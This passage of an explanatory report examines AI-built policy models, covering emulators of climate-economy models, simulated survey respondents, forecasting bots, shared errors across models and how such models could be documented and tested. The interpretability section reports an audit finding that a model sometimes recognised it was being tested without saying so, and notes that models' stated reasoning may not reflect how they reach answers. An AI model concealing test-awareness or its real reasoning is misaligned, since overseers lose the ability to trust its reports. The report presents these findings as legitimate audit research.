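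Both checks compare a simulator with its imitation. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a learned policy "can only be as valid as the underlying simulator". They think it may be easier to identify paths that lead to disaster than to confirm that a recommended path is the best, and identifying those paths would be a more modest and believable use of the method.

### Simulated populations

An IAM usually represents people as consumers who respond to prices. Modelers can use language models to include opinions and habits, because language models can answer questions as if they were a particular person.

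In the best-known study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each. They gave each interview to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would. According to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), they compared the model's predictions with the participants' own answers, which the model had not been shown. They also asked participants the same questions again two weeks later, because people do not always repeat their own answers.

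Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gives the headline result: on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the agents reached 85% of the participants' own consistency. This doesn't mean that they got 85% of the answers right. The score is a ratio:

normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy ÷ person's agreement with their own earlier answers

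Twin-2K-500, a later data set, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to several hundred questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that simulated versions of these people matched their real answers about 72% of the time, or 88% after normalisation for how consistently people repeat their own answers. The two figures imply that people agreed with their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

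Even plain accuracy can make a simulation look better than it is. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a model that predicts yes for everyone is right 80% of the time without distinguishing between individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore used the Twin-2K-500 data to measure whether the simulated people differed from each other in the same way as the real ones. The average correlation was only 0.197, where 1 would be a perfect match. Giving the model everything known about a person, rather than just 14 demographic facts such as age, income and political party, improved the correlation but did not make the model significantly more accurate.

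Governments usually care more about groups than individuals, and a model could be poor at predicting one voter but good at predicting the electorate. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, provide the strongest test of this. They asked 16 language models to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer, and expressed each model's accuracy as a number of randomly chosen real people:

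r = V ÷ G

Here V is the average variance of one person's answer, G is the model's average squared error, and r is the number of people whose answers would give an estimate as accurate as the model's. For a question that splits a population 60 to 40, V is 0.48. A sample of 23 people would typically miss the true share by about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 would miss it by about 1.5 points.

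On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were as informative as a sample of 6 to 23 people. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49. The models probably did better on the newer polls because those came mainly from the United States and Western Europe. On surveys such as Afrobarometer, which cover populations less visible online, even the best model was only as informative as a sample of 13 to 17 people.

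Results on the older surveys also show signs of memorisation. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model overall, was worth 345 people on questions from the General Social Survey but at most 79 on any other survey programme. The 2024 interview study also used the General Social Survey. Knowing the national results would not reveal how one participant answered, but possible memorisation is a reason to prefer tests on new questions.

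Bang and colleagues also tried simulating a panel of 16 people and asking each one separately. This did not consistently measure opinion more accurately than asking the model for the percentages directly.

Simulations are more useful when combined with real data. On a set of weekly American polls, the best model's predictions were as informative as polling 31 people, which rose to about 50 when researchers gave it the real results for half the questions. For a subgroup such as young voters, the figure rose from 27 to 163 when the model had the overall result. But when pollsters had asked the same question a few weeks earlier, the old answer alone was as informative as polling 286 people, far more than any model without access to it.

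Predicting what people will do after a policy change is harder to test than predicting survey answers. Imam trained a model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries. The model starts from a reference figure, usually the national result, and predicts how a group will differ from it. On held-out questions, almost all from surveys of a familiar type, its error was 12% lower than that of a statistical model based on demographics. On surveys conducted after the release of its underlying language model, it was less accurate than assuming that each group still differed from the national result as it had in the previous survey.

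Imam then applied the model to a planned metro closure, using 1,425 simulated passengers who represented about 28,300 residents. A standard formula for how travellers respond to delay predicted that 9.3% would change their behaviour. The model raised this figure to 11.8%, with a stronger response among people under 40. Without the formula's figure to start from, the model predicted 45%, and its prediction barely varied with the length of the delay. The more sensible prediction of 11.8% therefore came mostly from the standard formula.

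The closure has not happened yet, so nobody knows which prediction is best. Imam founded the company that sells the simulation platform and has not released the model or its training data. But he recorded a digital fingerprint of the prediction and its scoring rule in advance, so he cannot change either unnoticed after seeing the results.

### Forecasts that events can test

AI forecasters have the most direct record of accuracy, because anyone can check their predictions within months. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, programs that use language models to make predictions. A typical question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

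Metaculus has published the instructions for its own bots. The language model receives the question, the exact rules for deciding the answer, a summary of recent news and the date. Before giving a probability, it has to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome could happen. The instructions include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. More elaborate bots run several searches at once and combine the forecasts of different models.

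To compare bots with people, Metaculus gives some of the same questions to ten professional forecasters and hides their answers from the bots. It combines the ten best bots' forecasts into one forecast and the professionals' into another, then scores the two against each other. A score of zero means they did equally well.

The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the following season. The professionals were still slightly ahead, but the difference was tiny compared with the variation between questions, so the result is a statistical tie, which does not prove that the two teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten.

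A second benchmark gave a similar result. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Its latest human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim and says that language models have not matched superforecasters in the company's client work, although it calls that a small sample. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and it cites a large lead for the professionals on Metaculus that does not fit the results of spring and summer 2026. But its objection to using old human forecasts is fair. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence because people and bots answered the same questions at the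 same time.

These results support using AI forecasters for questions such as whether a parliament will pass a carbon tax by June. They are much weaker evidence that AI can forecast what the tax would do to emissions by 2050, because they come from short-term questions, whose forecasts can be scored soon. A forecaster can also give a probability for the tax's effect in 2050, but nobody will be able to score it for decades, or ever if the parliament rejects the tax.

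### GATE, a hand-written model about AI

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is easy to confuse with these models. It is an IAM of the effects of AI on the economy, built by a research organisation that studies AI trends. People wrote its equations, so it is a model about AI and not an AI-built model. It has three parts:

1. The AI development module turns spending on chips, data centres and research into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
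2. The automation module turns effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can perform and the number of "digital workers" available for them.
3. The macroeconomic module calculates output, part of which people invest in more AI, and the loop starts again.

As in DICE, a solver in GATE chooses investment to maximise the discounted value of consumption for one representative household. Anyone can run the model in a web sandbox and change how much computing power full automation requires, how well AI can substitute for human work, how productive research is, and how quickly the economy can build new capacity. Users can also add uncertainty about AI progress or assume that investors ignore some of the wider benefits of research. For workers whose tasks AI takes over, GATE offers two extreme assumptions, either that all of them move smoothly to other tasks or that all of them leave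 the labour force for good.

Epoch AI lists several weaknesses of GATE. The model leaves out the supply and quality of training data, treats the set of human tasks as fixed although new ones may appear, and includes no productivity growth from sources other than AI. Because it models a single household, it can also show that automation makes the economy richer, but not whether the people who lost their jobs are poorer.

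Critics can find these weaknesses by reading the equations and test some of them in the sandbox. For example, a user who doubts the assumption about full automation can change one number and see how growth responds. ML-IAM also has a public web page with adjustable inputs, but users can't change the relationship it learned between carbon prices and coal use.

### Who uses them so far?

Hand-written IAMs are used in international policy. Rudd-Jones and colleagues note that a United Nations website lists 29 of them, and that one, GEMINI-E3, was used to project emissions under the national policies presented at the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow. There are few, if any, documented cases of governments, central banks or international bodies relying on an AI-built model to make a decision. The work published on such models in 2025 and 2026 consists mainly of experiments, demonstrations and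 proposals.

Everyday use has probably gone furthest in surveys. Bang and colleagues write that people use language models to test questionnaires, supplement groups with too few respondents and sometimes replace surveys altogether, but they do not identify public bodies that do this. Imam's metro study is closer to a public decision, but he describes it as a preliminary application and an integration test. It does not show that a transport authority used the prediction.

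Other researchers already use the output of some emulators. *Emulating an Integrated Assessment Model to Project Long-Term Emissions* (2026) describes an emulator that extends the results of a version of REMIND from 2100 to 2300, and large climate models use its scenarios as input. The emulator uses fitted cost curves instead of machine learning, but it shows how other work can start from an imitation of an IAM, much as it did from the RCPs. ML-IAM could be used in the same way, since Shin and colleagues suggest that researchers in fields such as water and biodiversity use it to generate their own scenarios.

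The IPCC has not yet decided how to use AI tools that are simpler than AI-built models. In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues write that it will have to make choices about using AI to find and assess literature and to communicate the results. These tools would help authors write a report and would not simulate a society or an economy, so the IPCC could adopt them without endorsing AI-built models.

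AI-built models have very little formal authority so far. None has the standing that IAMs have in the IPCC's reports, but an emulator could gain some of that standing because its results look like the IPCC scenarios it learned from. Informal influence is difficult to measure, because an official who asks a chatbot how farmers would react to a fuel tax may never mention the chatbot in the published assessment.

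## Where value judgements and shared errors enter AI-built models

Suppose an energy ministry uses a language model, a simulated population or an emulator to predict whether a grant would persuade households to replace gas boilers with heat pumps. People make choices at six points before the minister sees an answer, and evidence alone does not settle those choices. Critics can see some of them, as they can see the discount rate in an IAM, but have to infer others from the model's behaviour.

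| Where the judgement enters | Example | Can an outsider read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which texts, surveys or scenarios the model learns from | Sometimes the list of sources, but not their effect |
| Objective or reward | How many points a degree of warming costs | Yes, if the modellers publish it |
| Preference training | Which of two answers the raters preferred | Rarely, so testers infer it from the model's answers |
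| Prompt | An instruction to consider long-term interests | The text, but not its effect |
| Simulated people | Whom to include and how to describe them | The descriptions, but not the behaviour the model attaches to them |
| Summary for the decision-maker | Which result comes first and how certain it sounds | What the summary includes, but not what it leaves out |

Preference training is the stage in which developers adjust a language model towards answers that human raters, or another model, judge to be better.

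### Gaps in the training data

An emulator learns from scenarios that other models have produced, so it inherits their omissions. None of the scenarios that Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman criticised shows regional income gaps closing by 2050, so a generator trained on them has no example of that outcome. If its developers score it by how closely its output resembles the originals, a scenario in which the gaps closed would count as an error.

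Other futures appear in arbitrary proportions. Suppose that 800 scenarios from one IAM cut coal use by 95% and 200 from another cut it by 75%. An emulator whose inputs don't identify the IAM behind each scenario minimizes its squared error by predicting the average, 91%. This gives the first IAM four times the weight of the second, though nobody decided that it should. ML-IAM avoids this problem by having users choose which family of IAMs to imitate, but a generator whose only input is a climate category will reproduce the four-to-one mix.

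A judgement can also affect every training example without appearing in the data. The discount rates in the original IAMs influenced the timing of clean energy investment, and therefore the patterns that ML-IAM learned, but ML-IAM does not take the discount rate as an input. An emulator can include such a judgement as an input. *Meta-emulation* (2025) imitates the spread of published estimates of the social cost of carbon and includes the pure rate of time preference, so it can show how the estimates would differ if researchers had used the rates that the experts in Drupp's survey recommended.

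Policies lose detail before they reach the training data. Ou and colleagues point out that governments combine taxes, land-use rules, adaptation and support for innovation, while modellers often reduce these packages to a carbon price or support for a technology. An emulator of those models could estimate how a carbon price affects gas use, but not whether a heat pump grant works better when the government also trains installers.

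### A readable discount rate with unreadable inputs

In reinforcement learning, the modellers write down the reward, so critics can dispute it. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used an objective that is only partly readable.

They had four language models vote on policies on behalf of 100 fictional Americans. As a "delegate", the model predicted how the person would vote. As a "trustee", it estimated how good each outcome would be for that person. In one version it gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and a formula added up the scores:

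U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The trustee voted yes if U was higher for yes than for no. Anyone can read and change the discount factor α. A value of 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of about 2% a year, and 0.5 to about 15%. The language model produced the scores u, which have no published equation.

On 15 contested policies, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's default position, which is the one it took when it represented nobody. GPT-4o's agreement with its default position rose from 63% as a delegate to 83% as a long-term trustee, and Claude Sonnet's rose from 57% to 72%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

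One benefit of the shift was that the trustees voted more often with the experts on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and cutting carbon emissions. But every model's default position already matched the experts on these subjects, so the experiment cannot distinguish a model that follows the evidence from one that follows its default. Because the voters were fictional, nobody could check what was in their interest either. A ministry that lowers the discount rate to give future households more weight still risks giving more weight to the model's own opinions as well.

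### Time preferences and attitudes to equality

Researchers can estimate a model's unstated discount rate by offering it many choices. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 language models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers repeated each question 20 times, reversed the order of the options in half the repetitions, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices.

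A second test measured how models balance equality against efficiency. Each model assigned four workers to tasks over 30 rounds, with instructions to maximise the company's revenue and minimise differences in pay. Equal pay cost the company about 30% of its possible revenue. A score of 0 means the model put equality first, and 1 means it put revenue first.

| Model | Implied discount rate | Value today of $1 million in 30 years | Equality (0) or revenue (1) |
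|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | $327,000 | 0.21 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | $212,000 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | $40,000 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | $39,000 | 0.16 |

The table includes the lowest and highest rates among the 16 models. All 16 models' rates are above 3%, the highest rate that most of the experts in Drupp's survey were comfortable with. This comparison needs care because the models' rates come from choices about one user's $100, not about future generations, and *EconEvals* leaves open whether the rates carry over to other decisions.

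When the researchers added one of 36 names for the user to the prompt, the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the discount rates and the names explained almost none. An official who picks a model for this kind of question therefore also picks a discount rate, probably without knowing it.

A model's average score can hide large differences between its runs, however. Claude 4.1 Opus had an average equality score of 0.19, but each run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so an official who asked it only once could have received a low-scoring or a high-scoring answer.

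Other researchers have found less coherent time preferences. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not consistently become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose. The choice of models may explain the difference, since *Sparks of Rationality* included small ones such as Qwen3-4B, while *EconEvals* used mostly leading commercial models and found that newer ones were more consistent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) adds that the discount functions economists use for people may not suit AI agents. A single discount rate may therefore describe a model's behaviour poorly.

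It is also unclear whether the tests measure a model's own patience or its estimate of people's. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a chatbot's explanation of its choice, in which the chatbot said it had estimated a discount rate common among people. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. But if this one is right, a ministry that wants to know what it owes future households could get an answer that merely reflects ordinary human impatience.

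A ministry can make this particular judgement itself by writing its discount rate into the prompt, where critics can read it. When the *EconEvals* prompt specified an interest rate, the models made choices consistent with it 94% to 100% of the time.

### Political slant in policy advice

The largest study of how people perceive political slant in language models collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. People saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

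These ratings show how answers come across, but an accurate answer can look partisan if one party disputes the facts. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to measuring error. It tested 20 models on the direction of economic effects that researchers had already established, including cases where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect opposite results. Seventeen of the models were more accurate when the established effect was the one supporters of intervention would expect. The models' mistakes also tended to be in that direction. A model with this slant would be more likely to miss evidence that the heat pump grant had failed than evidence that it had worked.

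The slant could come from the training text, preference training or instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. Outsiders usually cannot separate these causes. The user's prompt can also affect the slant, because a model may adapt its answers to the politics it infers from the wording.

Instructions can reduce part of the problem. In the American study, a short request for neutrality significantly reduced the slant people perceived, especially among Republicans. But in the test of economic effects, adding one worked example to the prompt did not stop the errors from leaning to one side. The two studies tested different interventions on different outcomes, and a model that sounds balanced can still be wrong about what a subsidy does.

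Newer models may also have weaker political leanings. *EconEvals* cites an October 2025 OpenAI study that found less political bias in GPT-5 models than in earlier ones. OpenAI was assessing its own products, but other researchers ran the *EconEvals* test, in which GPT-5 put somewhat less emphasis on equality than GPT-4o.

In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score climate and sustainability policies that American local governments were considering. The resulting ranking roughly agreed with one from an informed human assessment. This offers some further reassurance, although GPT-4 and the human assessors could share a bias. The paper recommends using the scores, after some vetting, as a starting point for discussion, which is sensible because people can dispute each score.

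### Simulated people who are too alike

A ministry that simulates its public must decide whom to include. If it simulates only homeowners, the results leave out the grant's effect on tenants' heating bills. Anyone can see this choice in the list of simulated people, but the list doesn't show whether those people differ from each other as much as real people do.

Simulated voters may not differ from one another as real people do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, cite an experiment on creative tasks in which answers from different language models resembled each other much more than people's answers did. The experiment did not test simulated voters, but the weak correlation between simulated and real differences in the Twin-2K-500 data suggests a similar problem.

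If simulated people vary too little, a forecast can be badly wrong even when their average is right. Suppose that 2.5 million homeowners are willing to pay an average of $8,000 for a heat pump, which costs $12,000 after the grant. If the amounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $4,000, about 16% of the owners, or 400,000, would pay the price. If the simulated owners have the same average but a standard deviation of $2,000, only 2.3% would pay it, and the model forecasts 57,000 heat pumps. Checking the average willingness to pay would not reveal the mistake.

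Real data can reduce such errors. In Bang and colleagues' tests, the overall poll result reduced errors for subgroups. The ministry could give the model sales figures from a town that already has a grant.

### Guesses in the summary

At the end of the process, someone condenses the results for the minister, and a language model may write the summary. Its author decides whether to give one number or a range, and whether to admit that something is unknown. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures part of this behaviour. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the firm's original test, which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it did not know:

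wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + unanswered questions)

In the fall 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

A model that knows more can also give more wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the fall results, answering 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore suits a user who can check each answer, but a minister who can't do so is better served by Gemini 4 Carbon.

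The test shows that a confident tone means different things in different models, so the minister cannot tell from a fluent summary whether the model that wrote it would have left a gap where it had no information. Because the questions have known answers, the test does not measure how well a model gauges the uncertainty of a forecast.

### Asking several models the same question

An official who consults several models can rely on their agreement only if the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested whether they do, using two large sets of multiple-choice questions, one answered by 71 models and the other by 349. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

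Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Official advisers are likely to choose the best models available, whose remaining mistakes overlap most.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine statistically equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

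When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the correlation between their errors, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it. Panels of people were roughly twice as independent as the models.

The correct answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones.

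Even the average correlation can understate how often models all fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of them. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none, and the correlation between pairs would be the same. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times what their pairwise correlations predicted. No vote among the models could have produced a correct answer to those problems. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a joint failure.

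Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, the joint error is 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at a correlation of 0.26. If each model accepts only 15%, the joint error is 6.8% at a correlation of 0.36.

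In the experiment with 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures came from readings of the models' internal activity. With a second method of reading that activity, joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Consulting several models is still worthwhile. Chen found that a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality. Disagreement is also a useful warning that at least one answer is wrong. None of these experiments tested forecasts of policy effects, so nobody knows the correlation for the heat pump question. If it is similar to Kohli's, nine favourable answers would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

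When the question is about values, agreement among models is no evidence that their answer is correct. In the *EconEvals* test, 15 of the 16 models leaned towards equality. A majority vote among them would have made that preference look like a consensus.

### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Most tests of accuracy assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Juan Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using the model changes the data that people later compare it with. They measure a model's error as

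risk(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], where Z follows the distribution D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for the outcomes that people observe, "loss" for the size of the error, and E for the average over those outcomes. The distribution D depends on θ, whereas in ordinary prediction it is the same whichever model people use.

In the heat pump example, 400,000 owners would buy at the price after the grant, but the simulation forecast 57,000. Suppose installation companies believe the published forecast and train only enough staff to meet it.

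| Published forecast | Heat pumps that companies can install | Heat pumps installed | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57,000 | 57,000 | 57,000 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |

The forecast of 57,000 turns out to be exactly right, although it came from a mistake about how much owners differ. Every forecast up to 400,000 would have been just as accurate, so accuracy cannot show which forecast described demand correctly. A developer who minimises the risk in the formula has no reason to prefer 400,000 to 57,000. Retraining on the new sales figures would confirm the mistake.

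The outcome is different if companies rely less on the forecast. Suppose they can always install 200,000 heat pumps and add capacity for half the forecast number. A forecast of 57,000 then leads to about 229,000 installations, and the error is obvious. If the developers publish each result as the next forecast, installations rise to about 314,000, then 357,000, and keep approaching 400,000. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions on the loss, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the forecast.

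A performative forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts a shortage of installers and the government responds by training more, the shortage may never occur, even though the warning was sound.

How strongly a forecast's accuracy indicates skill therefore depends on who acts on the forecast. The bots on Metaculus probably have no effect on how many cars Tesla delivers, so their scores are evidence of skill. A ministry's published forecast of heat pump sales can affect those sales, because the companies that read it also determine how many heat pumps people can buy. Low sales after a low forecast could therefore reflect low supply. To find out whether demand was really low, researchers would need evidence that the forecast had not influenced, such as waiting lists or sales in a region where installers had never seen the forecast.

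## How AI-built models could be documented, compared and challenged

Suppose a city wants less traffic in its centre and is deciding whether to charge drivers $4 to enter or halve the bus fare from $2 to $1. A company sells the city an AI-built simulator in which a language model plays several thousand residents, each with a job, an income and a usual way to work. The city, the simulator and the figures below are invented.

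| Simulated result after one year | Charge for drivers | Cheaper buses |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in car trips to the centre | 20% | 9% |
| Net benefit to the richer half of residents | $24 million | $2 million |
| Net benefit to the poorer half of residents | −$4 million | $14 million |
| Total net benefit | $20 million | $16 million |

The charge looks better in these figures, and the council could vote on them the same evening. Climate modellers and their critics have developed ways to check such figures first, often after something had gone wrong. Most of these checks could work for the simulator, though some need the supplier's help.

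### A record of each version

The equations of DICE change only when a new version is published, but the simulator's supplier can replace the underlying language model at any time. The city could then ask the same question in March and in June and get different answers without knowing why. Each record should therefore describe a single version. The city should also store the simulated residents' answers, in case the supplier retires that version.

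| Entry | What the city would write down | What a critic could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Names and dates of the language model and the simulator | Check whether anything has changed since |
| Objective | The highest total net benefit | Propose another, such as the largest fall in traffic |
| Data | A travel survey and the bus company's ticket sales | Point out who is missing, such as commuters from outside the city |
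| Prompts | The full text, including the descriptions of residents | Reword them and see whether the result changes |
| Normative settings | A dollar counts equally for rich and poor | Ask for a run with other values |

The last entry decides the result in this example. If a dollar for the poorer half of residents counts w times as much as a dollar for the richer half, the two policies score

charge = 24 − 4w

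cheaper buses = 2 + 14w

With w at 1, the charge scores 20 and the buses score 16. The scores are equal when w is about 1.22, and at 1.5 the buses score 23 and the charge scores 18. A council that gives poorer residents' dollars a quarter more weight should therefore choose the buses.

The record should also show whether a simpler model gives the same answer. Transport planners often use an elasticity, the percentage by which trips change when a price rises by 1%. Suppose a car trip to the centre costs $10 and the elasticity is −0.4. The $4 charge raises the cost by 40%, so car trips fall by 16%. If each 1% cut in bus fares reduces car trips by 0.1%, halving the fare reduces them by 5%.

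The formula ranks the policies in the same order as the simulator. The city could use the formula, which anyone can check, for the question about traffic and keep the simulator for estimating who gains and loses. If the formula had reversed the order, the supplier would have needed to show which data justified the difference.

### What developers disclose

The city can't document what the language model learned in training, because only the model's developer has that information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they tell the public. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use.

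Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators, made several of them harder to satisfy and added companies that scored poorly. But some developers also stopped publishing information they had published before. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a web summary of the results, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

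No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. This gap would also affect the city's own tests, because the language model may have been trained on a report about an earlier fare cut in the city. It could then reproduce the result from memory, which would be little evidence of how well it would predict the effect of a new cut.

Choosing a model that anyone can download would not solve this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all offer such models, scored 30 on average. Outsiders can run these models without knowing what data they were trained on, just as they can run an open IAM without having the inputs behind a published scenario.

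The city does have some bargaining power as a customer. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses received about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the data, labour and computing power behind their models. Customers' demands may not be the reason, but these companies disclose much more and still sell their models. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour confidential disclosure. That may help a regulator, but a local group of bus passengers would not see the information.

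### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to find out how it produces its answers. If they could explain a language model completely, a critic might be able to look up its stance on bus fares as one looks up the damage coefficient in DICE. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that a complete explanation was long the main goal of Anthropic's team but has proven difficult. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

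Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. His evidence includes an old image model whose last layer seemed almost unreadable. After ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He calls the general claim a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, the city could find one neuron that responds to bus fares and another that responds to poverty and still not know how strongly a simulated pensioner reacts to saving $1, because that reaction could depend on thousands of neurons acting together.

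Partial tools could still help. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe the internal activity of a target model in words, and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so in its answers.

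An auditor could use the same method to look for signs that the simulator has identified a famous congestion charge and is reproducing what happened there. The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the auditor would have to test any such signs, for example by changing the details that identify the policy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their findings with independent methods. They released their tools for popular open models, but for a closed model the city would need the developer's cooperation.

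Reading a simulated resident's stated reasons is easier but may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a simulated driver says that the charge is too expensive, that explanation may therefore have had little to do with the driver's answer.

### A comparison fixed in advance

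Before running any models, the city should publish the questions, the inputs and the method of scoring. Otherwise the supplier or the council could choose the test after seeing which policy it favours. A protocol might have four steps:

1. **Choose models with different origins.** The city could compare its simulator with one based on another company's language model and with a conventional traffic model fitted to road-sensor data. Two simulators that share a language model should count as one, and even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.
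2. **Apply diagnostic shocks.** As in the carbon-tax experiments with IAMs, every model gets the same simple changes, such as charges of $0, $2, $8 and $40. A charge of $0 should change nothing, and a higher charge should not increase car traffic. Changing the order in which the prompt lists the two policies should make no difference either.
3. **Test on recent events.** The models predict the effects of fare changes and road charges that other cities introduced after the language models' training ended. Web search stays off. The city's own forecast cannot have influenced these outcomes.
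4. **Compare with a benchmark that uses no AI.** The elasticity formula predicts the same events.

The metro model that Imam tested without its standard formula would probably have failed the second step, because its prediction barely changed with the length of the delay.

A simple score for the fourth step is

skill = 1 − (simulator's mean squared error ÷ formula's mean squared error)

Suppose the typical error across ten events is 3 percentage points for the simulator and 4 for the formula. The skill is 1 − (3² ÷ 4²), or about 0.44. A score of 0 would mean the simulator is no better than the formula, and a negative score would mean it is worse.

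With only ten events, a single one can decide the result. If the formula's prediction was off by 10 points for one city and the simulator's was off by 3, leaving that city out would change the score from 0.44 to −0.35. The protocol should therefore require recalculating the score with each event removed in turn, the same test that exposed the Uzbekistan error.

Recent events are also useful as tests only for a limited time. When the developer releases a language model with later training data, that data may cover all ten cities, so someone must keep collecting new cases.

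### A right to rerun

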